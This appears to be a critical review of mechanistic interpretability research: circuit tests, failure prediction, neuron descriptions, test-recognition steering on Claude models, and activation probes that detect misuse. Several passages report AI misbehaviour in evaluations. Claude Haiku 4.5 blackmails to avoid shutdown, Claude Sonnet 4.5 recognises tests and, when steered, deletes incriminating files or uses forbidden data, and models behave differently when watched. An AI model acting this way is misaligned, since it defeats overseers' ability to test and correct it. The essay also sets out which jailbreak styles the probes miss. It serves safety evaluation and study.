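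The strict test of performance assumes the circuit is equal to the model unless there is enough evidence against it, so a circuit that is worse than the model is more likely to pass when there is little data. Suppose the model does better than the circuit on 60% of inputs. With 20 inputs, the likely result is 12 to 8, and two equal competitors would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time. With 1,000 inputs, the likely result is 600 to 400, and the chance of a split that uneven between equal competitors is less than one in a billion. The looser tests are weak because most random circuits do so badly that a mediocre circuit can beat them.

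### Proofs that use the explanation

Jason Gross and colleagues set the most demanding standard in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They used explanations of small transformers to prove a minimum accuracy on a simple task, picking the largest number in a list. Running a network on every possible input also proves its accuracy, but for four numbers from 0 to 63 that takes 64⁴ runs, about 16.8 million. Someone who understands the network can cover many inputs with one argument. For instance, if the network attends much more strongly to larger numbers, checking the cases where the two largest numbers are close may be enough.

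"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" tested 102 strategies for proving lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the network, and more accurate explanations gave tighter bounds. But the small approximation errors in a short proof add up, so an explanation that is roughly right may guarantee very little about the network's accuracy.

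A valid proof guarantees what it states about a model's accuracy, but it can do so without any understanding of the model, for example by checking every input. So people should judge a proof by its length as well as its guarantee. The guarantee covers only the inputs in the theorem, and nobody seems close to proving anything like this about a large language model in ordinary use.

### Predicting when a model will be wrong

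Most people who rely on a model would settle for a warning when it's about to make a mistake. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether knowing a model's mechanism helps to provide that warning, mainly using Llama 3 8B. In one task, the model decides whether an item's price is between two amounts. The proposed mechanism checks the price against each limit and combines the results.

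They began with ordinary questions and searched for the part of the activations that holds an intermediate result, such as "above the lower limit". They learned which part they could swap between questions to change the answers as the mechanism predicted, and then used that part in two ways.

In counterfactual simulation, researchers take the intermediate result that the model computes for a new question, perhaps one with prices in lira, and copy it into the model's runs on several questions it answers correctly. If the model computed that result in the usual way, those runs should now give the answers that the mechanism predicts. The more often they do, the more likely the model's answer to the new question is to be right.

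Value probing needs fewer runs. The researchers train a classifier to read the intermediate result from the activations, using questions the model gets right. If the classifier gives a clear reading on a new question, the model has probably computed the result normally. If the reading falls between two values, the answer is more likely to be wrong.

They compared both methods with two that ignore causal role. One uses the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to its own answer. The other is an ordinary probe at the last token of the prompt, trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. The scores below are AUCs, the chance that a random right answer ranks above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. Each cell has the score on ordinary questions, then the score after a change that shouldn't affect the answer:

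| Task and change | Confidence (best version) | Last-token probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, new currency format | 0.804 → 0.631 | 0.955 → 0.627 | 0.888 → 0.777 | 0.907 → 0.856 |
| Mary and John, names from another language | 0.935 → 0.767 | 0.822 → 0.607 | 0.804 → 0.611 | 0.999 → 0.997 |
| Recalling facts, new examples in the prompt | 0.836 → 0.739 | 0.895 → 0.858 | 0.603 → 0.652 | 0.924 → 0.931 |
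| Exam questions, distracting text added | 0.810 → 0.770 | 0.804 → 0.694 | 0.798 → 0.774 | 0.785 → 0.810 |
| Suppressing knowledge of Harry Potter, new wording | 0.682 → 0.739 | 0.940 → 0.648 | 0.774 → 0.649 | 0.919 → 0.772 |

On ordinary price questions, the last-token probe was the best of these methods. With a new currency format, it was little better than guessing, while counterfactual simulation still worked well. Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes that Huang and colleagues tried. Google DeepMind's team had hoped for this kind of robustness from SAE probes but didn't get it. One likely reason is that Huang and colleagues chose their features by their effect on the answer rather than by whether a person can interpret them.

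The advantage was smaller where the researchers knew less about the mechanism. The exam questions cover subjects from law to algebra and share little except the multiple-choice format. On the ordinary versions of those questions, counterfactual simulation did slightly worse than confidence. Swapping certain activations in early layers reliably changed the answers, but those activations were poor predictors of mistakes, probably because the model computes them equally well whether or not it gets the answer right.

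The results may overstate how useful the method is in practice, for two reasons. First, counterfactual simulation takes several extra runs per question, and Huang and colleagues didn't compare it with using those runs to rephrase the question and check whether the answers agree. Second, they tested on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Suppose a method catches 80% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 20% of right ones. In a balanced test, 80% of its warnings are correct. If only 5% of answers are wrong, as in some of these tasks, it correctly flags 4 answers in 100 and wrongly flags 19, so only about 17% of its warnings are correct.

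### A pattern that predicts without causing

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Victoria Li and colleagues trained hundreds of small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data equally well. One accepts any string with as many closing brackets as opening ones, and the other accepts only strings in which the brackets are properly nested. The rules give different answers for strings such as ")(", which the training data left out, so networks that were equally good on familiar strings could behave very differently on new ones.

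When a network's attention on familiar strings followed the nested structure of the brackets, the network was likely to apply the nesting rule to new strings. The attention pattern therefore predicted behaviour on unseen data, but the attention heads that showed it didn't always cause that behaviour. Some networks still followed the nesting rule after the researchers removed those heads.

Huang and colleagues found that features with a causal role were the most reliable, but they compared different questions put to one model. Li and colleagues compared different networks, so the two results may not conflict. Whatever leads a network to learn the nesting rule may also tend to produce nested attention, even if the network ends up not needing it. Nested attention could then be a sign that a network has learned the rule without being the cause, as a symptom is a sign of a disease. Such a sign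 has to be calibrated on many cases, which Li and colleagues could do with their hundreds of networks but a company with one large model could not.

### Which feature will change the answer?

In the May 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner of Anthropic tried to predict, before steering, which of several similar features would have an effect. When they asked a Claude model for the colour of grass, two features related to "green" became active. They had similar top examples and promoted similar words. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

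The researchers then looked at which later features each of the two features feeds into, ranking the connections partly by how often the connected features are active together. The feature that changed the answer fed into features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other, which had seemed to do nothing, fed into features for hex codes, the six-character codes that programmers use for colours. This led the researchers to test it on a question about the hex value of green, where it should matter if it was really about hex codes. Suppressing it changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

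They also tried ten groups of three to five similar features, in each of which only one would change the answer to a given question. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features from most to least likely. A score of 0 means that it always put the right feature first, and random ranking gives 0.5:

| What Opus saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| Top examples | 0.457 |
| Top examples and promoted words | 0.446 |
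| Top examples and later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The improvement is modest. In a group of five, a score of 0.355 means the right feature ranks about 2.4 on average, compared with 3 for random ranking. Ten groups is also a small sample. If each group counts as one observation, random rankings would have a standard error of about 0.12, so 0.355 is only a little more than one standard error better than chance. Goel, Kauvar and Turner present the results as preliminary.

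With only five candidate features, it would be easier to steer with all of them than to predict their effects. Predictions become more useful when there are thousands of candidates or when each one takes a lot of work to test. In a scenario where Claude Haiku 4.5 could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, researchers found several features related to desperation. Only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation instead of discussing it, and only that one led to blackmail when they turned it up. This is a single case, but it's closer to the sort of problem an auditor would face.

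### Are neurons predictable?

If a model's own neurons were easy to describe, researchers could test predictions about them without training an SAE first. In an October essay, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in Qwen3-32B have one main job. In 2023, the OpenAI project that had GPT-4 describe neurons found only about 1.7% of them interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The two figures come from different models and measures, and Cammarata warns that the 90% depends on the cutoff for ignoring weak activations and on what counts as one job.

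Tigges and colleagues tested the claim more rigorously in November, on a different Qwen model. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it. Another model, making predictions from that description, distinguished passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In another test, the researchers switched a neuron off, which made the Qwen model's predictions worse, and then substituted activations simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a simulation could at best repair, though only where the neuron was strongly active. The descriptions also let the researchers write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token collection.

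The 95% is fairly easy to reach with random text. If a neuron responds to Colorado, the model only has to distinguish a passage that mentions Colorado from one about, say, tax law. Passages about Utah would be a harder test. The repair test is better because it checks whether the description captures the information the rest of the network uses from the neuron. The written text is impressive too, but an agent that tries enough passages might find one that activates the neuron strongly without understanding much, so it should be compared with an agent that gets the same number of attempts and no description. Tigges and colleagues used random directions as a control. A network with random weights would be a sensible addition, since random networks often produce readable features.

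Other groups have found some support for studying neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than the strongest baseline, classifiers trained on labelled examples.

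The most specific criticism comes from *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026). Goodfire had removed most neuron activations in a single model and reported a 2.9% rise in loss. inneratom-ai allowed the same increase in 23 open models and counted the neurons each needed per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Goodfire's test had also left one group of neurons untouched because the model always uses it. With that group included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 8%.

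Nobody can read 286,000 descriptions to find out why a model chose one word. An AI agent might, but then someone has to show that its summary predicts what the model will do. testingthewaters suggests a simple standard, that the explanation should be more informative than just reading the prompt. The same post proposes testing the explanation on unusual text, such as gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of the press coverage, reports that Neel Nanda considers the neuron work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. That assessment seems fair until someone uses the descriptions to predict a whole model's behaviour.

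### The AIMO challenge

A 2026 contest was meant to make prediction on unseen inputs a standard test. Its organisers took problems and models from the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), in which AI systems solve difficult maths problems. An entrant gets a problem, a model that solves it and a type of change to the problem, and must predict whether the model will still get the answer right after the change.

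*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition whose organisers write each problem as a short program, so they can change details such as a triangle's side lengths and calculate the new answer. If a model solves the original but gets most of the changed versions wrong, they label its reasoning spurious. They planned to use 150 problems for training and 30 secret ones for the final test. With at least eight models, those 30 problems give about 240 test cases. Entries run on the organisers' servers without internet access. Teams may use weights, activations, token probabilities or any statistics about the model's outputs, but may not train on extra labelled examples of the same types of change.

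The organisers tried two baselines on an 8B model before the contest. A probe on the activations was right 58% of the time, and a classifier that used the model's confidence during its reasoning was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The margins of error were wide.

The rules make this a good contest but only a partial test of interpretability, because an entry could win without explaining anything. It could perhaps write its own variations of a problem and check whether the model still answers correctly. Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, the contest's website, also describes a choice between two models for each problem, the best one that passes all the robustness checks and the best one that fails at least one. If the same few models usually pass or usually fail, an entry could score well by recognising the model. A baseline that uses only the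 model's identity would show how much this matters. The test also has only 240 cases, so a score of 69% has a margin of error of at least 6 percentage points, and probably more because the cases share 30 problems.

Entries were due by 25 October, and the organisers scheduled a workshop for 11 December but don't seem to have published results as of early December. Another contest could supply a strong behavioural baseline. In AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, which Stanford researchers ran until 30 November, teams predicted whether AI systems had answered benchmark questions correctly. The contest uses the Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A team that says 80% gets 0.04 if the system was right and 0.64 if it was wrong, so the score penalises overconfidence.

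### A protocol fixed in advance

A complete test could use the price task. The hypothesis is that Llama 3 8B checks the lower limit, stores the result in a particular part of its activations, and uses it to answer. If so, the model should make more mistakes on new questions when that result is missing or unclear. Before anyone collects new data, the researchers would publish the location of the stored result, the code for counterfactual simulation and every setting.

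Someone outside the team then writes 1,000 questions in forms that nobody has tried on the model, such as prices spelled out in words, or temperatures instead of prices. The researchers publish a score for each question before anyone checks the answers. They also publish scores from two baselines. One is the model's confidence, and the other is how often the model gives the same answer when the question is reworded, using as many runs as counterfactual simulation does.

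The hypothesis passes if its AUC is at least 0.05 higher than that of the better baseline. If the model gets 200 of the 1,000 questions wrong, an AUC of around 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.015, so luck would rarely produce a lead that large. Anything less is a failure, even if the method beats the baseline on temperatures but not on prices. If the model makes fewer than 50 mistakes, the test is inconclusive. The researchers should write down beforehand which claim they will give up if the hypothesis fails. They might say that doing worse than the confidence baseline would count against the method's usefulness, while a score near 0.5 would count against the mechanism itself. They can still propose a repair, such as a different location for temperatures, but they must test it on new questions.

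Few interpretability researchers publicly register their criteria before running their tests. Huang and colleagues chose their settings on ordinary questions and then tested them on changed ones. This prevents much of the same overfitting, but readers have to trust that they didn't go back and adjust the settings. Howe and Jacopin both registered their criteria publicly in 2026, and both reported failures that might otherwise have gone unreported. There is a reason to copy them in neuroscience, where, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts, different research groups analysed the same brain data to answer the same question and got different results.

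## Use by AI developers in testing and monitoring

AI companies use activations to test models before release and to watch for misuse afterwards. Some researchers take this as evidence that mechanistic interpretability works, while others think it shows only that reading activations takes little compute.

### A model that recognised its tests

Google DeepMind's team opened its case for pragmatic research with an example from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic tested it in 100 invented scenarios where it could do something unethical, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, reports that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios and Sonnet 4.5 in none. But in more than 80% of them, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it seemed to be in a test, so the improvement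 might reflect better behavior or just a better ability to notice tests.

The researchers tried to stop it noticing. They ran the model on the sentence "The following is a fictional scenario" and on the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional". They took the activations at the last token of each and subtracted one from the other:

v = h_fictional − h_real

Then they steered the model away from the direction v at every token of a test scenario. They made four such directions from pairs of prompts about fiction or testing, and took another ten from SAE features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream".

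Subtracting any of the 14 directions made Sonnet 4.5 mention tests less often. Subtracting some of them also made it misbehave. The misbehavior rate was between 0% and 5% of scenarios for most directions and reached 8–9% at most. The "roughly 8%" that Google DeepMind quotes is therefore the result for the directions that caused the most misbehavior, and is still lower than Sonnet 4's 11%.

As a control, the researchers also subtracted ten random SAE features. These reduced talk of tests by less and never led to misbehaviour, which is evidence that the effect doesn't come from just any strong intervention. The evidence would be stronger with more random features. Even if 26% of random features could cause misbehaviour, a sample of ten would include none of them about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰). The 8–9% was also the highest result from 14 attempts. The random features matched the other SAE features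 in size, but not the directions made from pairs of prompts, whose sizes varied. Directions made from pairs of sentences on an unrelated subject, such as formal and informal letters, would have been a closer match.

### Side effects of steering

The steering may have had effects besides suppressing the model's recognition of the test. In one scenario, the steered model deleted incriminating files without reasoning about it, which is unusual when Claude models misbehave without steering. Anthropic suggests that the steering may have made the model take whatever actions were available, or made it worse at reasoning. The direction used for steering could also mix recognition of tests with ethical behaviour, so that subtracting it removes some of both. In another scenario, the steered model used data marked "do not use" while writing that this violated the policy. The model may behave this way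 when it doesn't suspect a test, or the steering may have weakened its ethical restraint.

One result counts against the explanation that the steering directions simply made the model less ethical. On a set of financial crime scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests only 10% of the time, and steering never made it misbehave. If that explanation were right, steering should probably have had some effect there too, unless the scenarios were too easy.

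The researchers also examined 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model without steering. Four of the SAE features predicted misbehaviour better than chance, but only weakly. So recognising tests probably explains some of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour, but nobody knows how much. A useful further test would subtract the same directions during realistic work that the model doesn't take for a test. If the model misbehaves more often there too, at least part of the 8% is a side effect of the subtraction.

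Google DeepMind also cites this case as evidence against SAEs, because the best direction came from a single pair of prompts, but that conclusion depends on the test. In longer conversations run by an automated auditor, the two directions that increased several kinds of bad behaviour were the one from the fictional/real pair and the SAE feature for fake or suspicious content. The two methods seem to have done about equally well there, which is still disappointing for SAEs, since they take far more work than writing two sentences. But the SAE let the researchers find the feature by checking which ones had become more active on such tests during training, so they didn't have to guess in advance that the model was becoming suspicious, as they would have to when writing the sentences.

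### Did it change a decision?

Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 and called it very likely one of the most trustworthy systems yet released. The steering experiment probably added to the company's confidence, because none of the directions made the final model behave worse than Sonnet 4 on these tests. If misbehaviour had risen to 40%, Anthropic would have had a good reason to delay, so the experiment could have changed the decision to release, though it seems not to have. The researchers recommended more realistic tests and said that audits of a model's internals should become standard in pre-release testing.

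A clearer change came with the next model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes a passage in which Anthropic declined to publish full results from its tests for blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. Anthropic didn't trust the results because Haiku 4.5 had often written that it was in a test. This decision didn't depend on interpretability, since anyone could see the evidence in the model's output.

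### System cards when written reasoning is less informative

Reading the output works less well if models stop writing down such suspicions, which is part of why Anthropic changed its research priorities. Written reasoning can also become misleading if a company rewards a model based on that reasoning, since the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic exposed its models' reasoning to this kind of pressure "quite a lot".

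Anthropic's later system cards therefore include more evidence from inside the model. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly. The first finding does not establish that the model recognises tests. Tests for blackmail contain far more blackmail than ordinary requests do, so activations could separate the two even if the model did not represent whether it was in a test.

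Anthropic tried to measure whether Claude Mythos 5.2 suspected it was being tested. An investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript from the automated audits, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

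cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimated how the model's behaviour changed, or even in which direction. This is a serious gap. A model that behaves better in 43% of its tests because it recognises them is much more worrying than one that only becomes more cautious about formatting.

There is also reason to doubt the 43% itself. To give a 6, the judge has to decide that a thought caused a choice, but when Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tried activation oracles, NLAs and SAEs on ordinary behaviour, the tools' output almost never showed whether one thing had caused another. Anthropic could check the scores by steering. If the scores are accurate, suppressing test recognition should change the model's choice much more often in transcripts that scored 6 than in those that scored 1.

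Explaining a real incident is harder still, because investigators start with one bad action and many possible causes. So far, there is little public evidence that investigators have used activations to establish the cause of an incident. The Russian replies from early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, for example, were caused by the training data, which people could inspect directly. If a model attacks a computer system, investigators might find that a feature for concealment was active just before the attack, but the feature could be a response to the plan to attack rather than a cause of the attack. They would need to recreate the situation many times, suppress the feature, and check whether this prevented the attack more often than suppressing a random feature did.

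### METR's outside check

In August 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Its *Risk Report* (2026) gives four reasons for thinking that severe, pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the details of how the company trained these models, and its assessment of their alignment. Evidence from activations presumably matters mostly for the last reason. The company lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

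The independent evaluator METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

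This suggests that evidence from inside the models did little to persuade METR. If it had been strong enough to rule out hidden misalignment, METR wouldn't have needed to rely on the models' limits. As models improve, those limits will become a weaker reason, and the argument would have to rely more on interpretability.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they didn't test the interpretability methods themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR kept its conclusions.

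### Probes that watch for misuse

Companies also use activations to detect people who are trying to misuse a model. The more usual method is a text classifier, a second language model that reads the conversation and flags anything dangerous. It can be accurate, but running it on every conversation is expensive. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that its classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points.

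A probe takes much less computation than a separate text classifier because the model has already computed the activations the probe uses. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to detect requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The probe computes a score at each token from the activations in all of the model's layers. During training, they averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word wouldn't trigger an alarm. They estimate that such a probe on the open model Gemma 3 27B would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small text classifier with 4 billion weights would take about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many.

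In the system they built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe checks everything and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a text classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe. They compared it with three systems that use only text:

| System | Computing cost | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Refusals per 10,000 requests |
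|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 100% | 18.7 | 7.3 |
| One classifier that reads both | 150% | 8.9 | 3.8 |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 3.6 |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 5.0 |

The system with the probe uses about an eighth as much compute as the best text-only system. If the oldest system in the table uses 23.7% as much compute as the model itself, as it did in 2025, the new one uses less than 1%.

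The probe let the system run with far less compute, but the table is weaker evidence about accuracy. The new system's 5.1 comes from a single weakness found in about 198,000 attempts. If it were as easy to break as the two-stage text system, people would still find at most one weakness in that many attempts about 48% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also compare its refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, and the two-stage system, which uses text classifiers alone, refused less than the new system, at 0.036%.

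The 0.05% figure comes from a month-long "shadow deployment", a trial run of the system on real traffic. People recruited by Anthropic spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break the system, and nobody found a method that got detailed answers to all eight dangerous questions.

### Probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind has put probes for cyberattacks into versions of Gemini that the public uses. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the work that informed this. Their main problem was long inputs. A simple linear probe averages its score over every token, so if someone hides a 100-token request in 900,000 tokens of code, the request contributes only 1/9,000 of the average. Their chosen probe instead calculates a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest. They compared both probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a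 language model they prompted to act as a text classifier:

| Error | Simple linear probe | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on short, ordinary requests | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks in very long inputs | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks spread over several messages | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
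| Missed attacks using known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Missed attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe is more than 10,000 times cheaper than Flash and has similar overall accuracy, but the two make different mistakes. A combination that sent about 8% of requests to Flash did better than either alone, although the margins of error were wide. These results come from test datasets, and error rates could differ on live traffic.

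Even a false-alarm rate of 0.7% would be too high for a probe that blocked people by itself. If one request in 10,000 is an attack and the probe catches 91% of attacks, it would flag about 77 harmless requests for every attack it caught. That is a good reason to use the probe to choose which requests get a closer look.

One recent probe seems to do much better than a text monitor. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained it for Beam, a language model from Reflection AI. The probe keeps a running memory of the conversation, which a simple linear probe doesn't. It caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a text monitor based on the language model Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. The probe needed its own graphics processor, but it slowed the model's output by only 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users. These figures come from tests, including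 replays of earlier attacks, so they don't show how well the probe works in live use. Alfano and colleagues also allowed it to flag up to 5% of a set of difficult harmless conversations, so its catch rate isn't comparable with that of a system that refuses only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

### Does a good probe show understanding?

A sceptic can accept all these figures and still deny that they support mechanistic interpretability. A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests must represent harm somehow, so a classifier trained on enough examples would probably find that representation even if no one understood the model. A working probe is therefore only weak evidence for any particular account of how the model computes, since it would probably work even if that account were wrong.

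The way companies build probes supports the sceptic. Cunningham and colleagues trained theirs to imitate a text classifier's judgments. Kramár and colleagues had AlphaEvolve, a system that improves programs by trying many variations, search for new probe designs. Starting from an existing design, it found one with a weighted error of 2.53%, compared with 2.64% for the probe the researchers chose. If an automated search guided by error rates can match the researchers, their probe doesn't seem to depend on much insight into Gemini.

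The best reply is that knowing where and how to read activations is itself a finding. Cunningham and colleagues' probe did best when it read every layer, and it got worse as they removed layers. The errors of the probe and a text classifier also overlapped less than the errors of two text classifiers. One possible reason is that the probe detects how the model interprets a request. If a request about nerve gas is phrased as a riddle, the model has to decode it before answering, but a separate classifier may never do so.

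That explanation makes the risky prediction that probes should have their biggest advantage on disguised requests. The Gemini results are mixed. The chosen probe missed far fewer known jailbreaks than Flash did, but it missed twice as many attacks rewritten as stories. Different kinds of classifier may also make different mistakes, whether they read activations or text.

These findings are real, but they are mostly about where information is in the model, and they leave open how the model computes it. The probes are useful without that explanation, just as the pulse was useful to doctors long before anyone knew that blood circulates. They pass the test of practical payoff more clearly than almost anything else in the field, but they provide little evidence that researchers can explain how these models work.

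A better understanding of the model could still improve the probes, but earlier attempts had mixed results. Google DeepMind's SAE probes did worse than ordinary ones on new jailbreaks, while counterfactual simulation, which uses features chosen for their causal effect, usually did better than an ordinary probe when the questions changed. A company could also use causal effect to choose features for detecting misuse. It could find the activations that cause its model to refuse, train a probe on only those, and compare it with a probe trained on all layers, using jailbreaks that people invent after both probes are finished.

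## Commercial products and discoveries in other sciences

AI developers that put probes in their own models mostly use tools their researchers built. Outside customers can buy something else, so their choices are better evidence that a tool is worth having, but few customers have said publicly what they use. The best-documented case is Rakuten, a Japanese technology company that worked with Goodfire, a startup that sells interpretability tools.

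### Personal data at Rakuten

Rakuten wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from the messages people send to its AI agent, and especially wanted to avoid missing any. It also had to use invented training examples to keep real customers' data out of training. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, by employees of both companies, describes the system. A second model, Llama 3.1 8B, processes each message alongside the agent. An SAE turns the second model's activations into 32,768 features, and a classifier uses these to decide whether each token is personal data.

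On real messages, the SAE probes missed less personal data than probes on the raw activations, whose performance fell much more in the move from synthetic to real data. Google DeepMind's team cited this result in favour of SAEs, but had predicted the same robustness for jailbreaks and not found it. The Rakuten result also surprised Goodfire, which suggests several possible reasons, such as a bigger difference between training and real data, a smaller dictionary, and Japanese text. Any of these could be right, but they are accommodations until someone tests them.

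The choice of baseline makes a big difference here. Goodfire measured performance with the F1 score,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of flagged items that really are personal data and R is the share of personal data that gets flagged. The SAE probe scored 96%, while prompting the same Llama model to do the job scored 51%. Larger models did about as well as the probe when prompted, but they cost 10 to 500 times as much.

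However, the researchers also fine-tuned DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, for the same task. It did as well as the SAE probes when an answer had to match the exact boundaries of a name or address, and better when a 50% overlap was enough. The savings over large models don't depend on the SAE either, since a probe on Llama's raw activations would save about as much. Goodfire's best argument for probes is that once Llama is running, each new category needs only one more small classifier. That could matter a lot to a company with dozens of rules, but it doesn't make the probes more accurate.

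Rakuten deployed the SAE probes, making this one of the few practical payoffs that an outside customer has confirmed. But the deployment provides no evidence about how Rakuten's agent works, because the probes read a different model.

### Training against hallucination

Goodfire has also used probes to train a model. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce hallucinations, or false claims, in Gemma 3 12B. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro use web search to check the claims in Gemma's answers, then trained probes to predict Gemini's verdicts from Gemma's activations. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep it, retract it or correct it. Two more probes scored the retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring ones more likely.

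The full system, which picked the best of 32 attempts at each correction, reduced hallucinations by 58%. Only 10 of those percentage points came from Gemma making fewer false claims in its ordinary answers. Another 13 came from the retractions and corrections themselves. The remaining 35 came from keeping them in the answer while Gemma wrote the rest, which seemed to make the rest more accurate. The system also made Gemma a little more cautious, with about 7% fewer checkable claims per answer.

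In a funding announcement, Goodfire described this kind of result as having "reduced hallucinations in an LLM by half using interpretability-informed training". That overstates the effect of the training. Without the probes, the trained model would reduce hallucinations by 10%, while the original Gemma, with the probes running and no extra training, reduced them by about 31%.

The probes compare more favourably with other ways of scoring corrections. When used to choose among 256 attempts, they did nearly 15 percentage points better than asking Gemma to grade its own corrections. The researchers spent about $3,818 computing rewards for the first 300 training steps, and estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064. A small text classifier trained on the same verdicts would be another useful baseline, since DeBERTa did well for Rakuten.

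Gemini both supplied the training labels and graded the results, so a system that had learned Gemini's mistakes would look better than it was. Prasad and colleagues did also check many results by hand. Training against a probe can also teach a model to evade the probe. They tried to prevent this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma, and saw no sign of evasion, but they acknowledge that longer training might change that. All of them work at Goodfire, and this was a research experiment rather than something a customer relied on.

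### OpenAI and other partners

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, including Goodfire, would examine its models. According to OpenAI's description, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, researchers from Goodfire will work inside OpenAI and use Goodfire's platform to monitor and debug training runs. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some. Mowshowitz says this arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

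If so, OpenAI is a Goodfire customer, which is relevant to the test of practical payoff but makes Goodfire a less independent judge of OpenAI's safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside evaluators "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive.

OpenAI's interest seems to have a practical origin. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's models had caused security breaches that summer. This shows that OpenAI thinks interpretability might help. Neither company seems to have published a finding from the arrangement yet, and the price OpenAI considered paying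 isn't evidence that interpretability has helped. A good record would list each problem Goodfire's tools flagged, whether anyone had already seen it in the model's outputs, and what OpenAI changed as a result.

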